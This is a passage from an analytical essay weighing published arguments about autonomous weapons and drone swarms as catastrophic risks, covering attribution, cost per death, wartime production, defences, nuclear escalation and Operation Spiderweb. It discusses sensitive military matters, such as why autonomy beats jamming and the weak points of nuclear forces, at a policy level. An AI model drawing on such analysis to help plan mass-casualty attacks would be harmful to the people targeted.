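The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) deals mainly with armed groups and forbids all states to help non-state actors acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their means of delivery. It defines means of delivery as missiles, rockets and "other unmanned systems" capable of delivering such weapons, so it has covered drones for over 20 years. But the definition includes only systems "specially designed for such use", so a drone built for photography or farming would not ordinarily qualify, and neither would a truck. Supplying the payload would still break the resolution, and for most attackers that prohibition is the more important one.

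### Who did it?

Aguirre thinks autonomous weapons are more tempting to use because they are hard to trace. Bogosian asked for examples of unclaimed attacks and objected that doubt about the culprit might slow retaliation and so prevent escalation. He also saw a conflict between saying that these weapons cause dangerous escalation and saying that their users consider them safe.

Users can be wrong about what is safe, so there is no contradiction. A government might expect to stay anonymous and then be found out, or its victim might retaliate against someone else.

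The September 2019 attack on oil facilities at Abqaiq and Khurais in Saudi Arabia, which came before Bogosian asked his question, is a good example of doubt about who attacked. It halted more than half of the country's daily oil output. Kallenborn and colleagues note that the Houthis claimed responsibility, but later evidence pointed to Iran. A false claim of responsibility can hide an attacker better than no claim at all. Neither Saudi Arabia nor the United States bombed Iran in response, which fits Bogosian's view that doubt slows retaliation, although both had other reasons to avoid a war. The wreckage included cruise missiles as well as drones, so the attacker did not need a new kind of vehicle to create doubt.

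In November 2021 drones carrying explosives struck the home of Iraq's prime minister, Mustafa al-Kadhimi, and no group claimed the attack. Far more often, drones have flown where they were not allowed and then left. Paterson and Khalil count at least 57 incursions over US nuclear sites between 2015 and 2019 and about 350 over US military installations in 2024, and report that weeks of investigation failed to identify the operators. Some of them may have been hobbyists, and none of the incursions was an attack.

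In the latest case, investigators may have little evidence of who sent the drones. On 13 November 2026 about six drones approached RAF Lakenheath, a British air base that American fighters use. The US military drove them off, but neither country recovered any of them, and Iran is suspected of sending them, according to Reuters' *US military repelled drones at UK airbase this month, FT reports* (2026). US officials said electronic jamming had helped turn the drones away, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *Six Drones 'Swarmed' a US Army Base In the UK* (2026). If so, the drones probably relied on a radio link or satellite navigation, so even drones with limited autonomy can leave their owner unidentified.

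These incidents support Aguirre's claim that drones are hard to trace, but they only partly support his claim about autonomy. A drone that needs no radio link gives investigators no signal to follow back to a pilot. But an attack would leave wreckage and prompt a much larger investigation than an intrusion does.

The payload would also leave evidence. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, so there would be very few suspects after a nuclear explosion, whatever vehicle carried the warhead. A biological attack is harder to trace, but that was already true without drones. The FBI took almost seven years to name its suspect in the anthrax letters. An untraceable vehicle therefore helps an attacker using explosives or a common chemical more than one using the payloads most likely to cause a global catastrophe.

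Aguirre and Bogosian could both be right, in which case the change in total risk depends on the relative size of the effects they describe. In the invented example, the small state with its old vehicle accounts for 480 expected deaths a year, including those from a one in a hundred chance that a successful attack draws in a major power and kills 50 million more people. If doubt about the culprit halves that chance but anonymity makes the state 50 percent more likely to attack, the total falls to 420. If anonymity instead makes the state twice as likely to attack, the total rises to 560. The two effects cancel out when the state becomes about 71 percent more likely to attack, and the evidence from incidents so far is not precise enough to show whether the real increase is above or below that figure.

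## Swarms that kill with ordinary explosives

Aguirre's main argument in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care* is that enough small armed drones could kill as many people as a nuclear weapon, using only bullets or small explosive charges. An attacker would not need uranium, nerve agent or a pathogen, which most would-be attackers can't get. Bogosian lists missiles, bombers and torpedoes to answer the claim that drones could carry WMD, but this doesn't address Aguirre's argument. Swarms armed this way should therefore be compared with older ways of killing many people with ordinary explosives.

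### Shells, mines and firebombs

Aguirre counts a weapon as a WMD if one person, acting through it, can directly kill many people with little support. Guns, tanks and aircraft fail this test because deaths rise roughly in line with the number of people doing the killing. The American firebombing of Tokyo in March 1945 killed about 100,000 people in one night, but it took some 280 bombers and 3,000 airmen, or one airman for every 33 deaths. The bomber that destroyed Hiroshima carried 12 men, and its bomb killed several thousand people for each of them. (The test works only if "support" leaves out the people who build the weapon, since more than 100,000 worked on the atomic bomb.)

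Artillery doesn't qualify either, because every gun needs a crew and a steady supply of shells. A landmine comes closer, since it kills without an operator present, but somebody has to lay it and it only kills people who come near it.

Most of the drones in Ukraine also fail Aguirre's test, because they don't come close to letting one person kill thousands. Ukraine's drone branch, the Unmanned Systems Forces, confirmed strikes on 90,470 Russian soldiers in 11 months, according to United24 Media's *Ukraine's drone strategy leaves Russia losing more troops than it can replace*. The branch makes up 2.5 percent of Ukraine's military, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine's drone chief reveals how much it costs* (2026). If the military has about 900,000 people, the branch hit roughly four soldiers for each of its members, which is very efficient for a modern army. Drones would pass the test only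 if software replaced the pilots, so Aguirre's claim depends on autonomy and not just on cheap drones.

Kallenborn (2020), in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*, uses two tests, scalable harm and poor discrimination between soldiers and civilians. He writes that 10,000 drones with large bombs and missiles would meet virtually any threshold for mass casualties. So would 10,000 crewed bombers, so scalability distinguishes swarms only if drones are much easier to field in large numbers. In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, he argues that they are easier to field because the aircraft are simple, 95 countries already had military drones, and turning them into a swarm mainly takes software and money.

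The second test excludes artillery and bombing, at least in principle. Kallenborn quotes the philosopher C. A. J. Coady, who wrote of Dresden and Tokyo that conventional bombing "need not be as indiscriminate as this". A bomber crew can aim at a military target even if its commanders choose a city. Landmines seem to pass both tests, because a mine explodes whether a soldier or a child steps on it, and an army can lay millions of them. Kallenborn distinguishes mines from swarms because mines cannot move. He notes that a gun turret that picks its own targets on the Antarctic ice threatens hardly anyone, but with wheels it could reach a research station.

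Under Kallenborn's discrimination test, a swarm would no longer count as a WMD if its software could distinguish soldiers from civilians well enough, which he accepts future software might do. Yet the swarm could kill just as many people, and its owner could still send it against civilians. Aguirre's test is more useful for estimating risk, because it concerns how many people it takes to carry out an attack and how many the attack could kill.

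### The cost of a death

Aguirre's cost estimate has four steps:

1. With near-future technology and mass production, a small armed drone costs $100.
2. Half of the drones succeed, so each death takes two drones, or $200.
3. Transporting the drones to the target doubles the cost to $400 per death.
4. Killing 100,000 people therefore takes 200,000 drones and $40 million.

Maas and colleagues compare this with published prices for nuclear weapons. The table shows the cost per death calculated from their figures, assuming that every warhead kills 200,000 people, Aguirre's figure for a 100-kiloton explosion over San Francisco.

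| Weapon | Price | Deaths | Cost per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre's swarm | $40 million | 100,000 | $400 |
| Minuteman III missile with one warhead | $38.5 million | 200,000 | $190 |
| Minuteman III missile with three warheads | $48.5 million | 600,000 | $80 |
| B-52H bomber with 20 B61 bombs | $140 million | 4 million | $35 |
| North Korean warhead, without a missile | $18 million to $53 million | 200,000 | $90 to $265 |

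The bomber's figure is unrealistically low, because the bomber would have to reach 20 cities as dense as San Francisco. But even the missile with one warhead costs half as much per death as the swarm. Maas and colleagues conclude that swarms look less cost-effective than most existing WMD, though not dramatically so. They cite a 1969 United Nations study that put the area-adjusted cost of civilian casualties at $2,000 with conventional weapons and $800 with nuclear ones, but they consider those figures badly out of date.

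These prices leave out development, which Aguirre says costs billions for a nuclear weapon. Suppose a state spends $5 billion on development and then builds ten warheads with missiles at $38.5 million each. The programme would cost about $5.4 billion and could kill 2 million people, which is $2,700 per death. A swarm able to kill as many would cost $400 per death, or $650 if it needed $500 million of development. If Aguirre's drones cost nothing to develop, a new nuclear state would have to build about 120 warheads before its programme became cheaper per death than the drones.

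Whether a swarm or a nuclear weapon is cheaper therefore depends on the buyer. The United States and Russia have already paid for their nuclear programmes, so another warhead costs them less than a swarm. A state with no nuclear programme would find the swarm much cheaper, if Aguirre's price is right. Maas and colleagues add that such a state might find drones easier to obtain, since they do not require closely controlled materials.

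Ukraine provides a rough check on the $400. Its ministry's data for June 2026 put the cost per enemy soldier hit at $3,032, according to Euromaidan Press' *$3,032 to kill a soldier on whom Russia spends $65,000*. Robert Brovdi, who commands the Unmanned Systems Forces, gave Reuters a much lower average of $918 per soldier eliminated over the past year. United24 Media reports a similar $882 per confirmed strike on personnel, which suggests that Brovdi's figure also includes soldiers who were hit but survived.

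Real drones have thus cost between two and eight times Aguirre's figure, and not every hit kills. But soldiers are harder targets than civilians because they dig in, spread out and jam radio signals, so an attack on a crowd might cost less per victim. At $3,032 per death, the swarm would cost slightly more than the ten-warhead programme, and at $918 it would cost about a third as much as the programme. It is therefore plausible, but far from certain, that a swarm would be cheaper for a new buyer.

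### From 2,000 drones to millions

Maas and colleagues judged in 2022 that swarms were unlikely to cause a global catastrophe in the near term, largely because of production limits and cost. They based their view of production partly on a 2019 forecast by the defence information company Jane's that the world would buy more than 80,000 surveillance drones and 2,000 attack drones over the following decade. Jane's presumably meant large, reusable aircraft, and its forecast can't be used to estimate how many armed drones a country at war can make.

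| Year | Ukraine, drones of all types | Russia, small piloted attack drones |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 800,000 | No comparable figure |
| 2024 | 2.2 million | No comparable figure |
| 2025 | At least 4 million | About 4 million |
| 2026, planned | Over 7 million | 7.3 million |

The Ukrainian totals up to 2025 come from Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026*, and the Warsaw think tank OSW (2025) gives the same figure for 2024. Wall's *Ukraine Eyes Drone Production Topping 7 Million Units* (2026) attributes Ukraine's plan for 2026 to the Defence Ministry. РБК-Україна's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів* attributes the Russian plan to Ukrainian intelligence. The Russian figure for 2025 follows from a statement by Ukraine's General Staff, reported in RBC-Ukraine's *Russia plans millions of FPV drones this year* (2026), that Russia planned to add 3 million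 to the previous year's output.

Other estimates for 2026 are higher. President Zelensky said in July that Ukraine was making 10 million drones a year and aiming for 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). Yehor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, told РБК-Україна that Ukraine would make 8 to 9 million first-person-view drones (FPVs) alone, which are small piloted attack drones. The European Union's defence commissioner, Andrius Kubilius, says Russia plans to use 20 million drones against Ukraine in 2027 (Билык 2026, *20 миллионов дронов*).

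The difference between the estimates of 7 and 10 million drones a year hardly matters here. At the lower rate, Ukraine makes 2,000 drones in about two and a half hours. Jane's had forecast that many attack drones for the whole decade. On Aguirre's assumption of two drones per death, killing a million people would take 2 million drones, which Ukraine could build in 15 weeks.

The war in Ukraine so far suggests that an attacker would need far more than two drones per death. The UK Ministry of Defence estimated that 415,000 Russian soldiers were killed or gravely injured in 2025, and attack drones were causing as many as 80 percent of Russian casualties, according to Forces News' *Drone kills*. That is about 332,000 people. Ukraine's forces were due to receive 3 million FPV drones that year, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine on track to receive total of 3 million FPV drones* (2025),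 so there were about nine FPVs for each drone casualty. Roughly one in five Russian casualties over the whole war has been a death. If drone casualties follow the same pattern, each death took about 43 FPVs, and a million deaths would take 43 million.

But only about 30 percent of the targets that the Unmanned Systems Forces hit were personnel, and the rest were mostly vehicles, equipment and positions. Counting only that share of the drones lowers the figure to about 13 drones per death, or 13 million for a million deaths. Ukraine and Russia together planned to build more than that in 2026, so limits on production alone no longer rule out a global catastrophe, even at wartime rates of success.

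More drones also don't kill proportionally more people. ArmyInform's *Russian Losses From Ukrainian Drone Strikes Exceed 300,000 personnel this year* (2026) gives Ukraine's count of 302,000 Russian casualties from its drones between January and late October 2026. That is about 30,000 a month, compared with 28,000 a month in 2025, although Ukraine planned to increase drone production by three-quarters. The comparison is loose because the two casualty figures come from different governments. One likely reason is that the Russians adapted by attacking in smaller groups. Firsov says they used to send 30 to 50 soldiers at a time and now send two to four.

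Ukraine would have killed some of these soldiers with artillery if it had had enough shells. Its FPV drones appeared in 2023 in response to a shell shortage, according to the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (2026). The number of people drones kill is therefore an upper limit on the deaths they add, and probably well above the true figure.

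Maas and colleagues' conclusion has held up best on delivery. They expected power, range and payload to limit very small drones, and worried more about the production of drones with useful range. Nearly all of the recent growth has been in short-range drones. Ukraine makes about 300 long-range drones a day, or 110,000 a year, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026). That is between 1 and 2 percent of its planned output. Russia has ordered more than 100,000 for this year, which Ukrainian military intelligence calls a bet on exhausting air defences (Katola, *Russia replaces its missiles as fast as it fires them*, 2026).

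The V-1 offers a rough guide to how many people 100,000 long-range drones could kill. If one in ten arrived, as in the CSIS data on Shaheds, and each of those killed 2.2 people on average, as the V-1 did in London, they would kill 22,000. That is about 2 percent of the million deaths that would count as a global catastrophe, and it assumes that a Shahed is as deadly as a V-1, though it carries roughly a twentieth of the explosive. Better targeting could raise the toll, but it would have to rise 45-fold to reach a million, and the deaths would also have to occur in several regions of the world.

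Maas and colleagues warned that production limits might not last, because a state preparing to fight an equally powerful one might build far more drones, which is what happened. Their other reasons for doubt were political and do not depend on how many drones factories can make. A state that can already destroy cities has little use for another way to do it, and hardly any state wants to kill a million people.

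### Range, warning and shelter

Bogosian's objections in 2020 were mostly practical. The $100 drones then on sale could fly about 100 metres, and consumer drones with a range of 1 to 8 km cost several hundred or several thousand dollars. Small drones would take time to spread across a city, and the first explosions would warn everyone else. Most people are indoors or in vehicles at any time, and the rest could take shelter until the batteries ran out. He thought an attack would probably be over in minutes. He also doubted that anyone but a state could make hundreds of thousands of autonomous weapons.

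Aguirre expected the weapons to improve, and also objected that Bogosian had considered only drones. Bogosian asked what other autonomous weapons Aguirre had in mind, and said he did not expect drones to be so destructive, even without special defences against them.

The objection about range is weaker than it was. Drones costing about $500 are now standard weapons in Ukraine, and pilots can fly some of them up to 40 km on a fibre-optic cable, according to the 2026 essay *Drone WMDs Don't Need Any New Technology*. That is enough to cross most cities, but something larger still has to bring the drones within range. For a target on another continent, the small drones are in effect the payload, and a missile, aircraft or ship is the delivery system. An attacker without any of the existing vehicles Bogosian lists may therefore have no way to get the swarm there.

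His objection about shelter has held up better. In the Ukrainian city of Kherson, Russian pilots have hunted civilians with small drones from across the river. A UN commission of inquiry reported in May 2025 that these attacks had killed almost 150 people in and around the city since the previous July. The commission called the killings crimes against humanity, but the toll is far below the 100,000 deaths in Aguirre's example. The attackers relied on human pilots and had a limited number of drones, so a sudden attack by a huge autonomous swarm could be much worse. Residents who survived by staying indoors also gave up much of ordinary life, which fits Aguirre's point that countermeasures are burdensome even when they work.

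### Defences and autonomy

Kallenborn counted far more defences against drones than against other WMD. They include machine guns, lasers, microwave weapons that destroy electronics, jamming, hacking and nets. One inventory listed 537 counter-drone systems for sale. Many of these were unproven in 2020, and some work only against particular drones, as nets don't stop drones that travel on the ground.

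Many have since been thoroughly tested. Ukraine built 100,000 interceptor drones in 2025, and they are over 60 percent effective, according to the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Ukrainian Defense Industry* (2026). *Drone WMDs Don't Need Any New Technology* reports that three-quarters of all drones never reach their targets, whereas Aguirre assumed half. With his other figures unchanged, this higher loss rate would double the cost to $800 per death.

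Intercepting an attack can cost more than launching it. The United States has spent millions of dollars to intercept Shaheds costing tens of thousands over the Strait of Hormuz, according to the same essay. A rich country can afford this for a while, particularly to protect ships or bases. But the Shahed is a large, slow drone that flies a fairly predictable course. Small drones are harder to see on radar and to shoot down among buildings, so success against Shaheds is little evidence of how well a city could stop a swarm of small drones.

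Autonomy matters most because it helps drones resist jamming, which is the most important defence against drones in Ukraine, according to the essay. A drone that navigates and chooses targets by itself needs neither a radio link nor satellite navigation. Fibre-optic drones already resist jamming, but each needs a pilot, so one person could not operate the huge numbers of them in Aguirre's argument.

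Full autonomy was still uncommon in 2026. Human pilots flew most small attack drones in Ukraine, and software often took over only for the last part of the flight. But a 2021 UN report, cited by Maas and colleagues, suggested that a Turkish Kargu-2 drone had attacked retreating soldiers in Libya without human control. Aguirre had cited the Kargu when Bogosian objected that nobody seemed to be developing such weapons in public.

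The essay argues that armies' continued reliance on drone pilots is falsely reassuring. Pilots remain necessary largely because a drone at the front has to tell friend from enemy, see through camouflage and attack armoured vehicles. An attacker who does not care which civilians die could use much less capable software. The argument is serious, and it weakens any inference from armies' slow adoption of autonomy. However, it concerns what is technically possible, and nobody has yet shown that a swarm of the necessary size would work.

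### Could a swarm deter a superpower?

Kallenborn thinks swarms could be very effective at causing mass casualties, especially against undefended people, but would make poor strategic deterrents. A deterrent has to be reliable. The threat of a swarm attack may fail if the opponent believes it can shoot down, jam or deceive most of the swarm, whereas a nuclear warhead that gets through does enormous damage at once. Nuclear weapons are therefore likely to remain the better deterrent for states that have them.

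*Drone WMDs Don't Need Any New Technology* argues that existing technology is already close to allowing cheap drone swarms that could threaten whole cities, and that these could give rogue states a non-nuclear way to threaten superpowers. It describes swarms as easier to control than biological weapons, which might spread back to the attacker, and better able than chemical weapons to threaten an entire city. It accepts that swarms would add little for the great powers.

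Kallenborn compares swarms with nuclear weapons, but the essay compares them with chemical and biological ones, so the two positions conflict less than they seem to. A swarm could be a worse deterrent than a nuclear warhead and still be the best that a small state can get. The two do disagree about defences. Kallenborn expects an opponent to have many options, whereas according to the essay, cities would be too large and crowded to protect.

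Even if the essay is right about cities, a small state would have trouble making its threat to a distant superpower believable. It would have to show that its drones could reach that far, and the most obvious proof would be a missile or aircraft with enough range, which the superpower already knows how to watch and attack. If the state relied on secrecy instead, demonstrating the threat would help the superpower find the drones. A swarm would be more useful against a neighbour, where range is less of a problem, and could plausibly discourage an invasion.

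### When the victims are the attacker's own people

Most of Bogosian's practical objections assume a city whose government is trying to protect it, so they are much weaker if that government is the attacker. It controls the territory, so its drones do not need long range or a way past air defences, and people in hiding can't count on help arriving. Kallenborn warns that some states may see autonomous swarms as weapons of genocide, because software might select people by visible signs of ethnicity. Maas and colleagues also name genocide and internal repression as possibilities that need more research.

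Governments have committed genocide without drones. In Rwanda in 1994, the killers murdered at least half a million people in about 100 days, mostly with machetes, clubs and guns. A swarm might not be faster. But the Rwandan organisers had to recruit a very large number of people to do the killing, and some refused or hid their neighbours. Autonomous weapons could remove much of the need for recruits, which is the property Aguirre's test identifies. This would raise w in the formula by making a regime less dependent on its citizens' willingness to take part.

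Aguirre notes that drones would also appeal to a conqueror because they would leave buildings standing and the land quickly habitable, whereas a nuclear weapon would ruin much of what the attacker wanted to take. A drone campaign like this could conceivably kill a million people over months or years, but if it stayed within one country, it would fall outside Maas and colleagues' definition of a global catastrophe.

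## Raising the chance of nuclear war without carrying a warhead

Drones armed with ordinary explosives would have to kill a million people to cause a global catastrophe directly, but they could cause one without killing anyone if their use set off a nuclear war. Maas and colleagues, who doubted that swarms could kill a million people, saw much more potential for catastrophe in the interaction between military AI and nuclear weapons. Bogosian also conceded to Aguirre that the risk of escalation to nuclear war matters much more than some of the direct effects they had been arguing about.

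Autonomous weapons could raise the risk of nuclear war by making war easier to start, by fighting too fast for people to intervene, or by threatening the nuclear forces a country needs for retaliation. Bogosian's list of missiles and bombers is not a rebuttal to this argument, but a sceptic can still reply that other weapons already create the same dangers.

### How much a small change would matter

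In *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care*, Aguirre supposed that autonomous weapons would make nuclear war a tenth more likely, for example by raising its probability from 10 percent to 11 percent. Bogosian compared this with the 650,000 lives that automation might save over 30 years by preventing a quarter of the deaths in conflicts involving states.

The last column of the table shows how much the chance of nuclear war would have to rise to cancel that benefit. Aguirre rounds up the highest figure for added deaths to 150 million.

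| Values used | Deaths in a nuclear war | Chance of one | Expected deaths added by a one-tenth rise | Rise that cancels the lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre's lowest | 1 billion | 0.5% | 500,000 | 13% |
| Bogosian's middle | 4 billion | 10% | 40 million | 0.16% |
| Aguirre's highest | 7 billion | 20% | 140 million | 0.05% |

On Aguirre's lowest values, automation saves slightly more lives than it takes, but on the middle values it takes about 60 times as many as it saves. Bogosian doubts the assumed one-tenth rise in the chance of nuclear war, but that doubt rescues his case only if the true rise is more than 60 times smaller. A one-tenth rise means that autonomous weapons cause one nuclear war in 11, and causing about one in 600 would be enough to cancel the lives saved.

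Changing the number of lives saved makes much less difference. If automation ended every death in these conflicts, it would save 2.6 million people over 30 years, far fewer than 40 million. Even the assumption that it would prevent a quarter of the deaths is doubtful. Attack drones caused most Russian casualties in 2025, when perhaps 83,000 Russian soldiers died. Bogosian counted only slightly more deaths, 87,000 a year, for the whole world. People piloted most of those drones, so the war in Ukraine is not a test of full automation, but it does show that uncrewed weapons used in place of soldiers can also kill many soldiers.

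A much lower death toll could reverse the result. Bogosian pointed out that even a nuclear war might not involve major attacks on cities. If a nuclear war killed 40 million people instead of 4 billion, raising its probability from 10 to 11 percent would add 400,000 expected deaths, fewer than the number of lives automation might save.

For a war on the scale that both writers had in mind, the result depends mainly on the assumed change in the chance of war, and the direction of that change matters more than its size. If autonomy made nuclear war even 1 percent less likely, it would save 4 million expected lives on the middle values, in addition to any soldiers it saved. Nobody can detect an effect of 0.16 percent in the historical record, so the argument has to rest on how autonomous weapons would change the behaviour of governments. The same arithmetic applies to any other military technology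 that changes the chance of nuclear war by a fraction of a percent.

### Cheaper wars

In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) argue that autonomous weapons make war more likely because leaders lose support at home when their soldiers die, and machines can take those soldiers' place. A strong country could then attack a weak one with less opposition from its own voters. They also expect countries of similar strength to have more small clashes, any of which might escalate. They expect the problem to get worse as the weapons improve, even if fewer civilians die, because better machines can replace more soldiers.

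Bogosian replies that a lower threshold for conflict does not have to mean more deaths overall, since the extra conflicts may be minor. Bogosian adds that a government has less reason to escalate if the first losses are machines.

In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone over the Gulf. President Trump approved air strikes and then called them off, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would not be proportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. He might well have gone ahead if a crew had died. But the United States might also have kept a crewed aircraft further from Iran and avoided the shootdown. Using a drone may therefore have made the shootdown more likely and retaliation less likely.

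Uncrewed weapons could make clashes between nuclear powers more common while making each clash less likely to turn nuclear. Whether the total risk rises depends on which effect is larger. If clashes became 50 percent more common, each would have to be a third less likely to turn nuclear for the total risk to stay the same.

The most relevant recent conflict is the four days of fighting in May 2025 between India and Pakistan, two nuclear-armed countries that used drones against each other on a large scale for the first time. India began with missiles and crewed aircraft, so drones did not make the conflict possible. Drones also didn't keep it small, since both countries attacked each other's air bases before agreeing to a ceasefire.

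The threshold argument also depends on whether autonomy helps the attacker. Kallenborn, in *Swords and Shields*, agrees that war should be more likely when governments have less to lose by starting one, but he gives reasons to expect autonomy to favour defenders. They know the ground, can alter it to confuse an attacker's sensors, and can use cheaper machines that don't need to move. If defenders gain more from autonomy, a government can expect to gain less by starting a war, even if it would lose few lives.

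A nuclear power that is losing a war fought with autonomous weapons could fall back on its warheads. Aguirre notes that autonomous weapons could wipe out much of the military advantage that major powers have bought with decades of spending, because they improve as quickly as software. Russia already keeps shorter-range nuclear weapons partly to offset NATO's stronger conventional forces, and Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, expect Russia's losses in Ukraine to maintain or increase its reliance on them. Many kinds of weapon caused those losses, but losses to better drones could have the same effect.

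### Clashes at machine speed

Aguirre considers accidental war the most worrying possibility. Commanders want to predict what their own weapons will do, but an enemy can exploit behavior it can predict, so designers have a reason to make the weapons less predictable. Designers also have a reason to make the weapons react faster than the enemy's. Aguirre expects that when two forces with such weapons meet, they will respond to each other in ways nobody foresaw and too quickly for anyone to intervene.

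Something similar happened on the stock market on 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped drive the Dow Jones index down by about 9 percent. Most of the sudden fall and recovery took place within about half an hour. An exchange can suspend trading when prices move too fast, but no higher authority can suspend fighting between two hostile armies.

Unlike trades, weapons also have to travel. A propeller drone flying at 180 km/h needs more than half an hour to cover 100 km, however fast its software is. Escalation within seconds is therefore plausible mainly where the two forces are close together, such as warships in the same strait or aircraft along a border. Such a clash could destroy ships and kill hundreds of people before an admiral knew about it.

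A person would still have to order a nuclear attack before the fighting became a nuclear war, unless a government had broken its promises and automated that decision too. The leaders might have hours or days to decide how to respond to the sunken ships, but they would have lost the chance to stop the fighting while it was small, and might not know who had started it or why.

Leaders would have much less time if autonomous weapons damaged something needed for a nuclear decision. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones damaged a radar at Armavir in southern Russia that helps warn of missile attacks. People chose that target, but an anti-radar drone like the Harpy might hit a warning radar by mistake if its library of signals were too broad.

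Maas and colleagues add that autonomous weapons may raise the chance of nuclear war even if they are never used in combat. A government that believes its opponent's weapons will act first may rush its own decisions, and it may be wrong about what those weapons can do.

### Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers

The best evidence on drones as a threat to nuclear forces comes from Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's truck-launched attack on Russian air bases in June 2025. According to The Soufan Center (2025), Ukraine said its 117 drones hit 41 aircraft. Satellite images support a smaller number of losses. Kristensen and colleagues count seven Tu-95 and four Tu-22M3 bombers destroyed, and one more Tu-95 reportedly damaged. Both types can carry nuclear weapons. CSIS's *How Ukraine's Operation "Spider's Web" Redefines Asymmetric Warfare* puts the price of each drone at $600 to $1,000, so all 117 cost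 at most $117,000, not counting 18 months of preparation.

Pilots in Ukraine controlled the drones through Russian mobile phone networks, watching video from the drones' cameras. A free autopilot program called ArduPilot kept the drones steady when the signal lagged, and it can also follow a preplanned route. People chose the bases and the aircraft, but it is less certain how autonomous the drones were in the final dive. Ukraine had studied old bombers in a museum to find their weak points, and CSIS thinks software trained on those bombers likely helped with aiming. CEPA agrees this is possible but notes there is no direct evidence.

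Full autonomy would have made a similar attack harder to stop. Russia could have grounded the drones actually used by cutting off mobile data near its bases, but this would not have stopped drones that needed no pilot. Lawfare points out that an autonomous attack could also have used fixed-wing drones, which are difficult for people to fly remotely but use little more than a tenth of the energy of hovering drones. Fixed-wing drones could have carried more explosive or taken off from much further away.

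The effect on Russia's ability to retaliate was small. Starchak (2025), in *Ukraine's Drone Attack on Russia's Strategic Aviation Has Broader Implications*, gives estimates of 60 to 73 Russian strategic bombers at the start of 2025, so the seven lost Tu-95s were about a tenth of the fleet. Kristensen and colleagues count about 1,796 deployed Russian strategic warheads, of which 892 are on land-based missiles, 704 on submarines and 200 at bomber bases. Ukraine therefore destroyed about a tenth of the aircraft that would carry about a tenth of the warheads, or roughly 1 percent of the force. It probably destroyed no warheads, because Russian bombers do not normally carry them.

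Bombers were also the easiest part of that force to hit. They stood in the open because Russia had not built shelters for them, and close together because few of its airfields have runways long enough for them. *Did Ukraine Undermine Russia's Strategic Deterrent?* explains that Russia relies on its submarines and road-mobile missiles for retaliation. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, told Meduza that the bombers matter mostly for displaying power and readiness to act.

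### How Russia responded

Russia had changed its nuclear doctrine the year before. Its conditions for possible nuclear use include an attack on critical military infrastructure that would disrupt a nuclear response, and reliable information that drones or other aircraft have taken off in large numbers and crossed the Russian border. Spiderweb arguably met neither condition, since the losses would hardly have disrupted a nuclear response and the drones crossed the border in trucks.

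About a week later, Russia launched nearly 500 conventional drones and missiles at Ukraine in what the Soufan Center called a direct response. Mark Massa of the Atlantic Council concludes that analysts have exaggerated the risk of nuclear escalation from conventional attacks like the one on Russia, except for attacks that could destroy a large part of a country's arsenal. Starchak also thinks Ukraine's attack showed that Russia will not use nuclear weapons over such losses in a local war, partly because it now uses its bombers for conventional strikes.

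This is reassuring, but one attack is weak evidence. Even if each such attack had a one in five chance of causing nuclear retaliation, four out of five would pass without it. The next target might also matter more to Russia. Open Nuclear Network's *Beyond Borders, Below Thresholds* warns that Ukraine may wrongly conclude it could attack missile silos or submarine bases with equally little risk. A small drone could do little to a hardened silo, but it could much more easily damage a submarine in port or a missile on a truck.

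The slower effects may be worse than the immediate ones. Starchak feared that Russia would make up for its lost bombers by strengthening other nuclear forces, with no inspectors to check. The treaty limiting those forces has since expired, although Russia has indicated that it will keep to the limits for now. Russia has also moved most of its Tu-95s to Ukrainka, a base in its far east. They are now further from Ukraine, but a single successful attack there could destroy many more than seven.

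Starchak also asks how a country would identify the attacker if nobody claimed such an attack. Ukraine announced its part in Spiderweb, and it was already at war with Russia. If a third country destroyed American bombers in the same way during a crisis between the United States and China, Washington might blame Beijing. Maas and colleagues use the term "catalytic escalation" for a third party setting off a war between two others.

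### Drones that hunt submarines

Submarines matter more than bombers because they are the main reason a first strike cannot disarm a major nuclear power. War on the Rocks describes the fear that swarms of drones in the air, on the surface and under water would search the ocean for submarines, then follow or attack them. Baker (2024), in *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent*, thinks uncrewed vessels are already changing how much navies can detect underwater. An article from City St George's, University of London, suggests that by the 2030s sensors may make the oceans as transparent as radar made the skies.

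Sanchez (2026) disagrees in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, the most thorough recent assessment. He examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI, and found that only using AI to pick out a submarine's noise in underwater recordings really helps. He considers the improvement gradual and thinks a serious threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades. Stefanick (2025) also expects these submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years, because a navy can use much of the same technology to protect its own submarines, and he thinks protection will probably improve faster than detection.

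Chinese articles have made the much bolder claim that a network of sensors could reduce an enemy submarine's chance of survival to 5 percent. According to Asia Times, two RUSI analysts replied that this would take several layers of connected sensors, and presumably a great deal of data on how each submarine sounds. Drones in such a network would also struggle to communicate underwater, as Poseidon does.

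Even a 5 percent chance of survival for each submarine would leave an attacker with a serious problem. If a country has five submarines at sea and each independently has that chance, the probability that at least one survives is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23 percent. At a 20 percent chance each, it is 67 percent. A single survivor could destroy several cities. The attacker's odds would be better if one breakthrough exposed all the submarines together, but its leaders would have to trust a system that nobody had used in a war.

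Fear of attack could raise the risk of nuclear war long before detection works that well. Maas and colleagues warn that drones waiting near nuclear forces might convince a defender that a first strike was coming, even if the drones were there only to watch. The defender might then put its missiles on higher alert or build more of them. Better protection for nuclear forces would have the opposite effect. Kallenborn and Bleek accept that swarms could make these forces easier or harder to destroy, depending on who uses the swarms and how.

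### Six ways AI could lead to nuclear war

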